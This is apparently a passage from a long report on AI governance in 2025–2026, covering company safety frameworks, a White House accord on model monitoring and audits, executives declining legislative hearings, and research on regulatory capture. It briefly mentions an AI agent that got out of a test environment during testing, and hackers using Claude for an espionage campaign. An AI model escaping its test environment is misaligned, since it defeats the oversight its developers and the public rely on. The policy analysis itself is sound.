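A good framework also helps only if the company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no official had the job of deciding who was right.

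### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, contained the promise to pause that Amodei described to governments at Bletchley Park. The promise began as company policy, but the Seoul commitments later included a similar idea.

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company has swapped a fixed rule for Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

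Anthropic had three main reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped governments would turn such policies into rules for everyone, but they had become less interested in regulation. And one company probably couldn't build some of the safeguards for the most capable models without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company alone stopped training models.

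The last argument is partly convincing. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the less careful ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one loses the money and the models it needs for safety research. Anthropic also changed its promise openly, when it could have kept the wording and interpreted it more loosely.

But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its promise to pause was valuable only because pausing would be a sacrifice. The new condition lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Every other developer could use the same excuse, and if they all do, nobody will pause. Chris Painter of METR raised a different objection in the same Time article. He feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never trigger an alarm.

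The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. The promise had no exception for companies without a lead over their competitors. Anthropic could correctly answer that each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, but that is a serious weakness in the commitments.

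In November the company decided to delay training its next model, which shows that it is still willing to slow down. But it chose for itself when to delay and for how long, and no rule would have stopped it from going ahead.

OpenAI loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Both companies have therefore made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do, although each made its promises separately to governments that had hoped to limit such rivalry.

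### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though CityNews later named Altman in place of Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft had both signed the 2023 commitments.

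The accord fits on one page and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
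4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

The accord is a better response to the summer's events than the earlier promises would have been. It covers testing, which is when the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents happened. OpenAI staff had let tests continue after security warnings, and under the accord a board committee should hear about a failure like that.

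In other respects the companies promised less than in 2023. Accounts of the text mention no duty to publish the auditors' findings, tell the government about risks or let officials test a model before release. If the companies keep the audits private, researchers trying to repeat Wang and colleagues' work will have little to score.

The choice of auditor is another weak point. The companies and the White House did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) raised the question of who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may perform them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest,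 but in the United States a public regulator inspects those who audit listed companies, while AI auditors have no equivalent. The signatories also plan to write standards together at regular meetings, which raises the risk of regulatory capture.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has told companies to report incidents and warned that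 "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Congress has not passed a general law to back up that warning, though the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date. Outsiders will easily be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to see.

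### Do promises lead to laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary promises say companies can try out different methods before any becomes compulsory, and legislators can then write what works into law. The Biden administration took this view. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the second round of promises as a bridge to government action. Opponents answer that a signing ceremony makes the problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warned that a public promise can create the illusion that a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

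The history of the Seoul commitments mostly supports the first view. After the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets these laws and the EU's rules as signs of a worldwide convergence on frameworks that the companies developed first.

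The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on the developers of the most capable models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes a safety framework, or in some other way. Meta, which had signed the commitments in Seoul, refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty. Meta must still meet the act's duties, whereas a company that refused to sign in Seoul would have had no obligations under those commitments.

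SB 53 is also limited, because a developer must follow its framework but can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change. The law does make it riskier to ignore a promise that is still in the framework, because since 2026 critics have been able to accuse a developer of breaking the law as well as its word. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026 when the company released the coding model that House Democrats later asked about. OpenAI denied this.

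The 2023 commitments fared worse. Biden's executive order of October 2023 "built on" them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The order required companies to report safety tests, but Trump revoked it after 15 months. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they have outlasted the rule meant to strengthen them. Companies agreed in principle at Bletchley Park to government testing before release, but such testing is still voluntary in Britain and the United States.

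There is also some evidence that the accord delayed legislation. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised it as a statement of principles by the industry and did not commit to any legislation, Roll Call reported. When reporters asked Trump why the technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's safety bill that same day. The accord can't be the main cause of the delay, since Congress had failed to pass such a law for three years before anyone signed it, and Cruz had other objections to the bill. But leaders who did not want to legislate could cite the accord as a reason not to. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

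Not every Republican treated the accord as a substitute for law. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina thought the industry could first work out which rules it could accept, perhaps leading to some form of certification. The signatories wrote that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they didn't say when.

The promises that have become law so far mostly require companies to write things down and report accidents. Legislators have been much slower to adopt promises that would let an outsider examine a model or stop its release, where companies have more to lose. The next test will be independent audits, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an American group, wants Congress to require for all frontier developers. Its policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. The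 task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the accord's last deadline. By then the new Congress should know which companies have hired an auditor, and can ask to see the reports.

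## Why do some leaders decline to appear?

Executives who turn down a legislature seldom give detailed reasons. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic blamed short notice for missing an Australian Senate hearing. Nvidia cited unforeseen circumstances when Jensen Huang dropped out of the New Delhi summit, and Huang told a US senator that he was unable to attend her committee's hearing. Some of the legislators who were turned down suspect that the executives would rather talk in private. Huang's case best tests that suspicion because he refused to testify in June and then answered questions under oath in December, first in private and then in public.

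### The Australian Senate hearing of 1 October 2026

Sarah Hanson-Young's Senate inquiry into AI and data centres wrote to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asking them to appear at its next hearing, in Canberra on Thursday 1 October. Press reports do not give the date of the letters, but the inquiry seems to have sent them between 24 September, when Australians learned of the Medicare breach, and 26 September, when Stan relayed the first report of them in the Guardian. The two men therefore had about a week's notice at most.

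OpenAI replied that it could not arrange for its executives to appear at such short notice. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had asked for another date because the invitation had arrived late the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would send executives from the United States and Australia, but the report did not name them or say which hearing they would attend. They were witnesses for the joint committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October, to which OpenAI also sent Jason Kwon. The joint committee had not asked for either chief executive.

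OpenAI said it would stay in touch with the Senate inquiry in case of further hearings. It is unclear whether the inquiry offered Anthropic the later date it wanted. Neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have given evidence to the inquiry by early December.

The complaint about short notice was fair with regard to travel. Both men had a White House meeting on 29 September, and a flight from Washington to Canberra takes about a day and crosses the date line, so they could hardly have arrived before the morning of the hearing. But Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council by remote link the week before, and Australian committees often hear witnesses by video. Neither company publicly explained why its chief executive could not testify that way. The short notice may also have left them too little time to prepare, which a video link would not have solved.

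When the invitation became public, Hanson-Young said, "This can't all be done behind closed doors," but she did not accuse either man of hiding. By then, Altman had discussed the breach with the prime minister in private. Kwon's public evidence in Sydney partly met her demand, but her inquiry had asked for the two companies' leaders and did not get to question them.

### Amodei and the House hearing on Chinese hackers

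Amodei had received a request from a more powerful committee ten months earlier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The House Homeland Security Committee, which had a Republican chair and could issue subpoenas, asked Amodei to testify about it on 17 December. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified instead.

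Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained the change. Graham was a sensible choice for this subject because his team studies what attackers could do with Claude, and he could probably answer technical questions that Amodei could not. He had less authority than Amodei to say how much the company would spend, or how much delay it would accept, to prevent another such campaign. The committee heard from Graham, and no public dispute over Amodei's absence seems to have followed.

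### Huang withdraws from the New Delhi summit

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was due to give a keynote speech at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and was one of its biggest attractions. The week before it opened, Nvidia announced that he could not travel to India "due to unforeseen circumstances". The company sent a delegation led by Jay Puri, an executive vice president, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels India AI Summit Visit* (2026).

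Nvidia did not say what the circumstances were, and the report gives no other motive. Huang would have had little to fear from the event, since keynote speakers do not face cross-examination. The hosts lost some prestige because of his absence, but Nvidia still announced its partnerships with Indian companies that week.

### Huang refuses a Senate invitation, June 2026

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invited Huang to testify at a public hearing on AI on 11 June 2026. Her letter appears in the committee's *Warren Calls on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang to Testify* (2026), dated Friday 5 June. She asked him to reply by Monday. Huang would have five minutes to speak and would then take questions. Warren wanted his views on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips abroad, and on Nvidia's business in China. She signed the letter alone, without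 the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott.

Huang had even less time to reply than Altman and Amodei would have that autumn. According to the Korean journalist 김, in *젠슨 황, 美상원 AI 청문회 출석 거부…실리콘밸리 초청 역제안*, he spent 4 to 8 June in South Korea, where he dined with the heads of large companies and signed an agreement with the memory-chip maker SK Hynix. This would have been a reasonable excuse, but press accounts of his letter do not say he gave it. He wrote that he would be "unable to attend" and invited Warren, or any other member of the committee, to Nvidia's headquarters in California to discuss its technology and how it could support American leadership. Bell quotes the offer in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines invitation to testify*.

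Warren answered that if Huang had time for a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a trip to meet President Xi Jinping, he could find time for Congress. Her staff asked Nvidia for other dates for him to speak to the committee in an open setting, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026). The request was shrewd, because a full diary in one week of June could not explain a refusal of every later date. At the June hearing, Warren said that Americans deserved to hear Huang answer hard questions "from both sides", according to a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Huang did not testify in public until December.

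People Matters' *Nvidia CEO declines Senate hearing on AI leadership and export controls* noted that NBC News could find no record of Huang ever testifying to Congress. He had met senators in private, at Chuck Schumer's closed forum in 2023 and with Senate Republicans in December 2025. In July, the month after the hearing, he was due at a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill bills that would keep advanced chips from China's military. Later that July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also arranged to host him, Stanciuc reported.

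Huang's private meetings are well documented, but his reason for choosing them is not. Warren, one of his sharpest critics, wanted tighter controls on Nvidia's sales, so he could expect hard questions from her. During a visit to headquarters, Nvidia's engineers could have shown senators how the company tracks its chips. But Nvidia would have chosen what the senators saw, and the visit would normally have left no transcript or sworn answers.

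### What changed in November

In the autumn the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had had a relationship with Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related, and had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed for smuggling the chips into China, which it denies. The relationship concerned the committees because it might have exposed Nvidia's secrets or affected how closely Nvidia monitored a customer. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. US authorities had announced no criminal charges against him over the reports when IBTimes UK published *Jensen Huang Given Until Friday to Answer Congress or Face Subpoena*.

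Three Republican House committee chairs now wanted to question him about the relationship and about Nvidia's defences against espionage. On 12 November they threatened him with a subpoena that would compel him to testify "in a format of the committee's choosing", according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify as Congress raises concerns*. They were offering a closed interview, so if he refused, he might have to answer the same questions in public.

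Negotiations ran past the chairs' deadline of 13 November. Four days later, the chairs announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) that Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had "voluntarily agreed" to transcribed interviews. CBS News wrote that Huang had agreed under threat of a subpoena. Both descriptions can be true, because the chairs never had to issue a subpoena. According to IBTimes UK, Scott also sought Huang's testimony that month, so the Senate request no longer came only from a member of the minority.

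The subpoena threat is the best-documented cause of Huang's change of mind, but other things changed that month too. He resigned as chief executive in mid-November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for him. This angered members of both parties, and Huang had his own reputation to repair as well as the company's. It is therefore hard to tell how he would have responded to a subpoena threat in June, before any of this happened.

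### What the closed session produced

The sworn interview on 1 December lasted nearly 12 hours. Only the chairs and senior Democrats of two committees took part, with one lawyer from each committee and Huang's staff and lawyers. The House Intelligence Committee was also due to take part, but its chair withdrew it the day before, according to its senior Democrat, Jim Himes.

Members gave reporters the first accounts. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted that some American AI chips had reached China despite the export rules, which he had previously denied. He did not say any were Nvidia's. He told the members he had left his phone and other devices in a room with Alice Huang, but had no reason to believe she had done anything to them.

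WXXI News also reported that Huang admitted regularly deleting his correspondence on messaging apps, including messages to and from Trump, and promised to preserve it in future. He also said that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony, with a reminder to be "thoughtful", and the committees received a copy of the guidance memo. He probably would not have volunteered either fact on a tour of his headquarters.

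Huang also used the session to argue for fewer restrictions on chip sales, saying that if Nvidia could not sell in China, its Chinese competitors would have a chance to catch up. Members found him far less forthcoming about what he had known of Megaspeed.

Teter answered questions the next day. Members told reporters that Jensen Huang had described Teter as the person responsible for complying with export controls, but that Teter said he was not in charge of compliance. AP quoted Meeks's conclusion that Nvidia had "nobody really in charge" of it. Teter also said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's relations with the Chinese government, which she did not get. Meeks said Jensen Huang had not mentioned this the day before.

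### What the public hearing produced

On 3 December, Huang spent more than three hours before the Senate Banking Committee, again under oath. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), listed several changes at Nvidia. The company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee on national security and export controls. The head of security would report directly to Huang. Nvidia had announced some of these changes on 30 November, the day before he first faced the House members, which suggests that the company wanted to have something to show them.

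In two days, Huang weakened his claim about Megaspeed from a statement about what the company had done to one about what he had believed. In his prepared remarks for the House, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". For the Senate, he wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so, that he had seen recent media reports raising more questions, and that he wanted "to get to the bottom of this".

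Senators focused on a November 2025 interview in which Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", at least ten months before the interview. He also said that Teter, the general counsel, had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list in June 2025, about five months before the interview. Huang said he had found out about the ban "sometime later" but could not remember when, and had learned the details behind Teter's decision only the week he testified.

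Warren asked Huang whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true. He replied, "I made statements that were truthful", and said that Nvidia, based on its investigations at the time, had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* noted that he never answered yes or no. Huang may be right about what Nvidia believed, because a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution before it has proof. But investors and officials who heard "no diversion" in 2025 would probably have wanted to know that Nvidia had already banned a large customer.

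Scott told Huang that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents relating to the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The House interview was almost four times as long and, unsurprisingly, had produced more new facts. In the Senate, voters and shareholders could watch Huang answer for his own public statements, and senators could use what Teter had said the day before. Once the House published its transcript on 4 December, readers could compare the two appearances.

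### Which reasons have evidence behind them?

The table lists possible reasons for an executive's absence and what supports each one in the Australian, House, New Delhi and June 2026 cases.

| Possible reason | Did the company or executive give it? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | OpenAI did, and an unnamed source did for Anthropic | The Australian inquiry gave about a week's notice |
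| A deputy knows more | Not in public | The companies sent people with relevant knowledge |
| Preference for private talks | No, but Huang offered a visit in place of testimony | Huang met senators privately before he refused and arranged to do so afterwards |
| Legal exposure | No | Nvidia had received Justice Department subpoenas by December |
| Share-offering rules | No | Nothing in these cases |
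| Fear of political theatre | No | Only the hostile tone of some hearings |
| No duty to attend | No | None of the invitations that they turned down was a subpoena |

Short notice is the only one of these explanations that someone close to a company gave. Nvidia's explanation of "unforeseen circumstances" is also documented, but is too vague to test.

Legal risk is a plausible explanation in Nvidia's case. Prosecutors and shareholders who sue can use a sworn answer that contradicts what a listed company told its investors. According to KIOS, a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible chip smuggling, some of them months earlier, and that investigators did not regard the company as a target. Some of the subpoenas may have arrived before Huang turned Warren down, but there is no evidence that they influenced him. His legal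 risk was almost certainly greater in December, when he did testify. Warren told him then that if he had committed crimes, "including based on the testimony today", prosecutors should pursue him.

In Australia, parliamentary privilege reduced the legal risk Altman and Amodei would have faced by testifying. OpenAI also sent Kwon to testify in public while an Australian government taskforce was considering whether the company had committed an offence.

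Share-offering rules are an even weaker explanation. American securities law restricts what a company may say in public before its first share sale, to stop it from stirring up demand before investors have seen the official documents. A lawyer at a company planning to go public might well advise its chief executive to say less. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited these rules in September, and both companies' chief executives spoke at the UN on 23 September and publicly called for slower AI development on 30 November. Nvidia has been listed since 1999, so rules about a first share sale cannot explain Huang's refusal.

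No executive has publicly said that he stayed away because he expected a spectacle, though hearings do give executives reason to expect one. In December Warren asked Huang whether he was the only chief executive in the world who did not read front-page stories about his own business, and some lawmakers "bluntly accused" him of lying, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Those questions were dramatic, but they had a serious basis, because newspapers had reported on the smuggling while Huang was denying it.

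An executive can stay away when he has no duty to attend, though that does not explain why he wants to. Warren belonged to the minority and could not issue a subpoena, and an Australian summons would have been of little use against two men in the United States. After the Hugging Face attack, The Next Web counted only one formal request to Altman backed by a committee, and it was for a briefing. Committees with real power over a witness can also accept a substitute, as the House Homeland Security Committee had the previous December when it let Anthropic send Graham. By contrast, the three House chairs threatened Huang with a subpoena and got him to appear.

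### Should the person who decides have to answer?

Companies can make a decent case for sending someone else. If other people handled the events, a chief executive can answer only from memory or a briefing, and may honestly have to say "I don't know." In Sydney, Kwon and Anthropic's David Orr probably told the committee more about the incidents than their chief executives could have.

One person can also accept only so many invitations. The Straits Times reported that the Canberra inquiry was one of several state and federal inquiries into AI in Australia alone. Huang had two appearances in Washington in one week of December, and the House Intelligence Committee had asked him to a classified hearing on the 9th. If every parliament insisted on the chief executive, the larger ones would get most of the available dates and smaller countries might hear from nobody. A committee that hears from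 a deputy is also better off than the New York City Council, to which SpaceXAI sent no witness in October.

A deputy cannot give first-hand evidence of what the chief executive knew. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the way people inside OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach "could have been much better", according to The Straits Times. But he could not say first-hand what Altman had asked his staff before meeting the deputy prime minister, or whether Altman wanted them to tell him about such incidents immediately. Those questions matter because if the chief executive never hears of an incident, it will not influence his decisions about when to stop testing or delay a model.

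In August, House Democrats asked for chief executives to testify about incidents that might be "the canary in the coal mine", Common Dreams reported. An engineer can explain how an agent got out of a test environment, but if the cause was underfunded monitoring or pressure to release a model before a rival did, the committee would need to question whoever set the budget and schedule.

It can be worth hearing from both a chief executive and a subordinate, as with Nvidia's Huang and Teter. Huang thought Teter was in charge of export compliance, but he was not. Members might have accepted Huang's account if they had not also heard from Teter, and they would not have learned what Huang believed from Teter alone. The contradiction suggested a weakness in how Nvidia was run, which neither man had described.

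The House questioned Huang before Teter, which was awkward because members could not ask Huang about Teter's evidence until they had another chance to call him. A committee that hears the deputy first can establish the dates and documents, then use its limited time with the chief executive on decisions that only he can explain. It can also better answer a company's objection that its chief executive doesn't know the details. This order would suit the Australian Senate inquiry, which can already read Kwon's evidence from Sydney and could offer Altman a video link and several weeks' notice. In Washington, Meeks wants his public hearings to include other Nvidia executives, Nvidia board members and Trump administration officials, so members could ask these witnesses about Huang's account and their own part in events.

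## Do executives' appearances shape the rules in their companies' favour?

Executives can influence how legislators think about AI, but there is little evidence that their appearances have changed a law. Some senators have repeated the industry's assumptions, but no study appears to have traced a clause in a law to an executive's testimony. In the best-documented case of a company changing an AI safety bill, Anthropic did so through a letter asking for weaker enforcement than its chief executive had recommended to the Senate a year earlier.

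Critics call this danger regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By that definition, it is not capture when an executive persuades a committee to adopt a rule that serves the public interest. The best-known theory of capture, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, is about established companies that seek strict rules to keep out rivals. Wei and colleagues also include companies that get weak rules or none.

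### From a witness list to a law

Influence can start with the invitation, since committee chairs and summit hosts choose who speaks. Wei and colleagues cite Chuck Schumer's closed forums of 2023. His top aide had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first forum. That may be a coincidence, as Microsoft was one of the largest companies in AI.

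Legislators also can't ask about an incident or a test result they have never heard of, and the company usually decides what to publish. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other companies still released such data.

A witness who names the risks and remedies early gives the committee a starting point. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics, and compared arguing with them there to debating strategy with the military. An AI ethics researcher complained that talk about text and image generators leaves police and military uses of AI unexamined.

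After a hearing, staff draft a bill and lobbyists propose changes to it, mostly out of public view. Sam Altman's licensing idea would have applied to his own company. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their outline for a law, but it went no further.

Companies do not sign summit declarations, but their ideas can get into them. Safety frameworks are probably the clearest case of an executive's proposal becoming law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei recommended them at Bletchley Park, ministers and companies took up risk thresholds in Seoul, and California then wrote the frameworks into law with SB 53. The British government had also asked for such policies, and METR had helped to develop the idea, so Anthropic was not solely responsible.

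### The assumptions that senators and witnesses shared

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The recordings total 15 hours and feature 21 witnesses. Altman testified at the first hearing and Amodei at the second.

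Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then marked statements in the testimony, each one to six lines long and usually about three, and grouped them into themes. As she worked, she wrote memos about which shared understandings of AI came up. She looked especially for ideas that relied on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest.

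She found three such assumptions, one of which was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but said current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that senators often dropped witnesses' caveats in this way.

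Another assumption was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in development, although some experts had called for one.

The last was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies' AI promotes American values and that regulation must not endanger the country's lead. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

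Leach concludes that these assumptions replaced evidence. They let speculative benefits outweigh present harms, such as energy use and discrimination, and made stricter rules look impossible or un-American. She also points out the contradiction in industry witnesses describing AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that regulation might stall it.

### What one reader's coding can show

Leach's quotations, which anyone can check against the transcripts, show that senators and company witnesses talked about AI in similar terms. It is harder to tell who influenced whom. Altman used the cancer example in May 2023 and Blumenthal used it in July, which is the order her argument requires. But Booker mentioned the genie in May, four months before Dally did, and Coons also spoke in May, before Gupta testified. The senators and witnesses could all have picked up these ideas from the wider public debate.

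The number of industry witnesses also depends on who counts as one. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the figure as ten of sixteen. Her table of all 21 witnesses lists eight under the technology industry only, three under both the industry and another label, such as academia, and two as former industry employees, which makes 13 at most. Several of those 13 were critics, including Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI.

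Leach doesn't mention a second coder or report how often each theme occurred. Another reader might have grouped the statements differently or paid more attention to testimony about danger. It would have been a useful check to have a second person code the transcripts independently, with the speakers' names removed.

Even perfect coding could not establish an effect on the law. That would require knowing what senators believed before the hearings and comparing them with senators who had heard different witnesses. It would also require a law to examine, and Congress did not pass one. Altman proposed a licence that an agency could revoke, and Blumenthal included licensing in his outline. Either proposal could have slowed AI and limited the companies' power, which is hard to reconcile with Leach's claim that neither man was willing to consider regulation that would do either.

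The hearings are also becoming outdated as evidence of what executives say. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were asking for slower development, and the White House objected.

### How insiders described the influence in 2024

Hearings are only one of several ways for companies to exert influence. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the EU. None of the interviewees worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

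Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Academia came up in ten and the management of information in nine. The status of executives and technical experts came up in seven, as did the media. An executive at a hearing can set the agenda and benefit from status, but most of the advocacy happens elsewhere. According to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Wei and colleagues also observe that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

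The numbers measure how many interviews raised each channel. They don't measure what it achieved. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Most were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about strict ones that protect large companies, and only three discussed effects on competition. They spoke before California's fight over SB 1047 and before Donald Trump returned to office, so their view that capture had not happened applies to early 2024.

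### When safety becomes an argument for waiting

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to hold off regulation. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing laws and changing future ones. For example, in its response to a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google wanted priority for techniques that protect personal data, and said these would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

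Yew and Judge's main example for advanced AI is testing. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerously capable, so a voluntary safety framework can rely on them. They also say the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. Governments and universities then help to improve the tests, often with company money. This makes the voluntary system look more scientific, but the science is still young enough to justify delaying detailed laws. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless.

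The companies' two claims are compatible. If a model explains how to make a weapon during a test, that is good evidence that it can, but if it doesn't, the testers may have asked badly. But this is at least as good a reason for a law that requires tests and lets a regulator update them as it is for no law.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see a resemblance to earlier industries' tactics. They compare a letter that members of Congress wrote against SB 1047 with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, both of which asked for firmer evidence before government acted. The comparison is a little unfair, because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, while in 2024 nobody had seen an AI catastrophe. They are more convincing when they argue that companies hold the evidence, so legislators who wait for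 proof before requiring any disclosure may never see it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported it.

Other critics go further. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to present AI rules as needless obstacles. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) consider the companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law.

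Companies can also use accusations of regulatory capture to stop regulations they dislike, as *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate accusers are sincere, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. A legislator who hears that a safety bill would only help OpenAI should therefore ask who is saying so and what they would prefer.

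### Who brings evidence to regulators?

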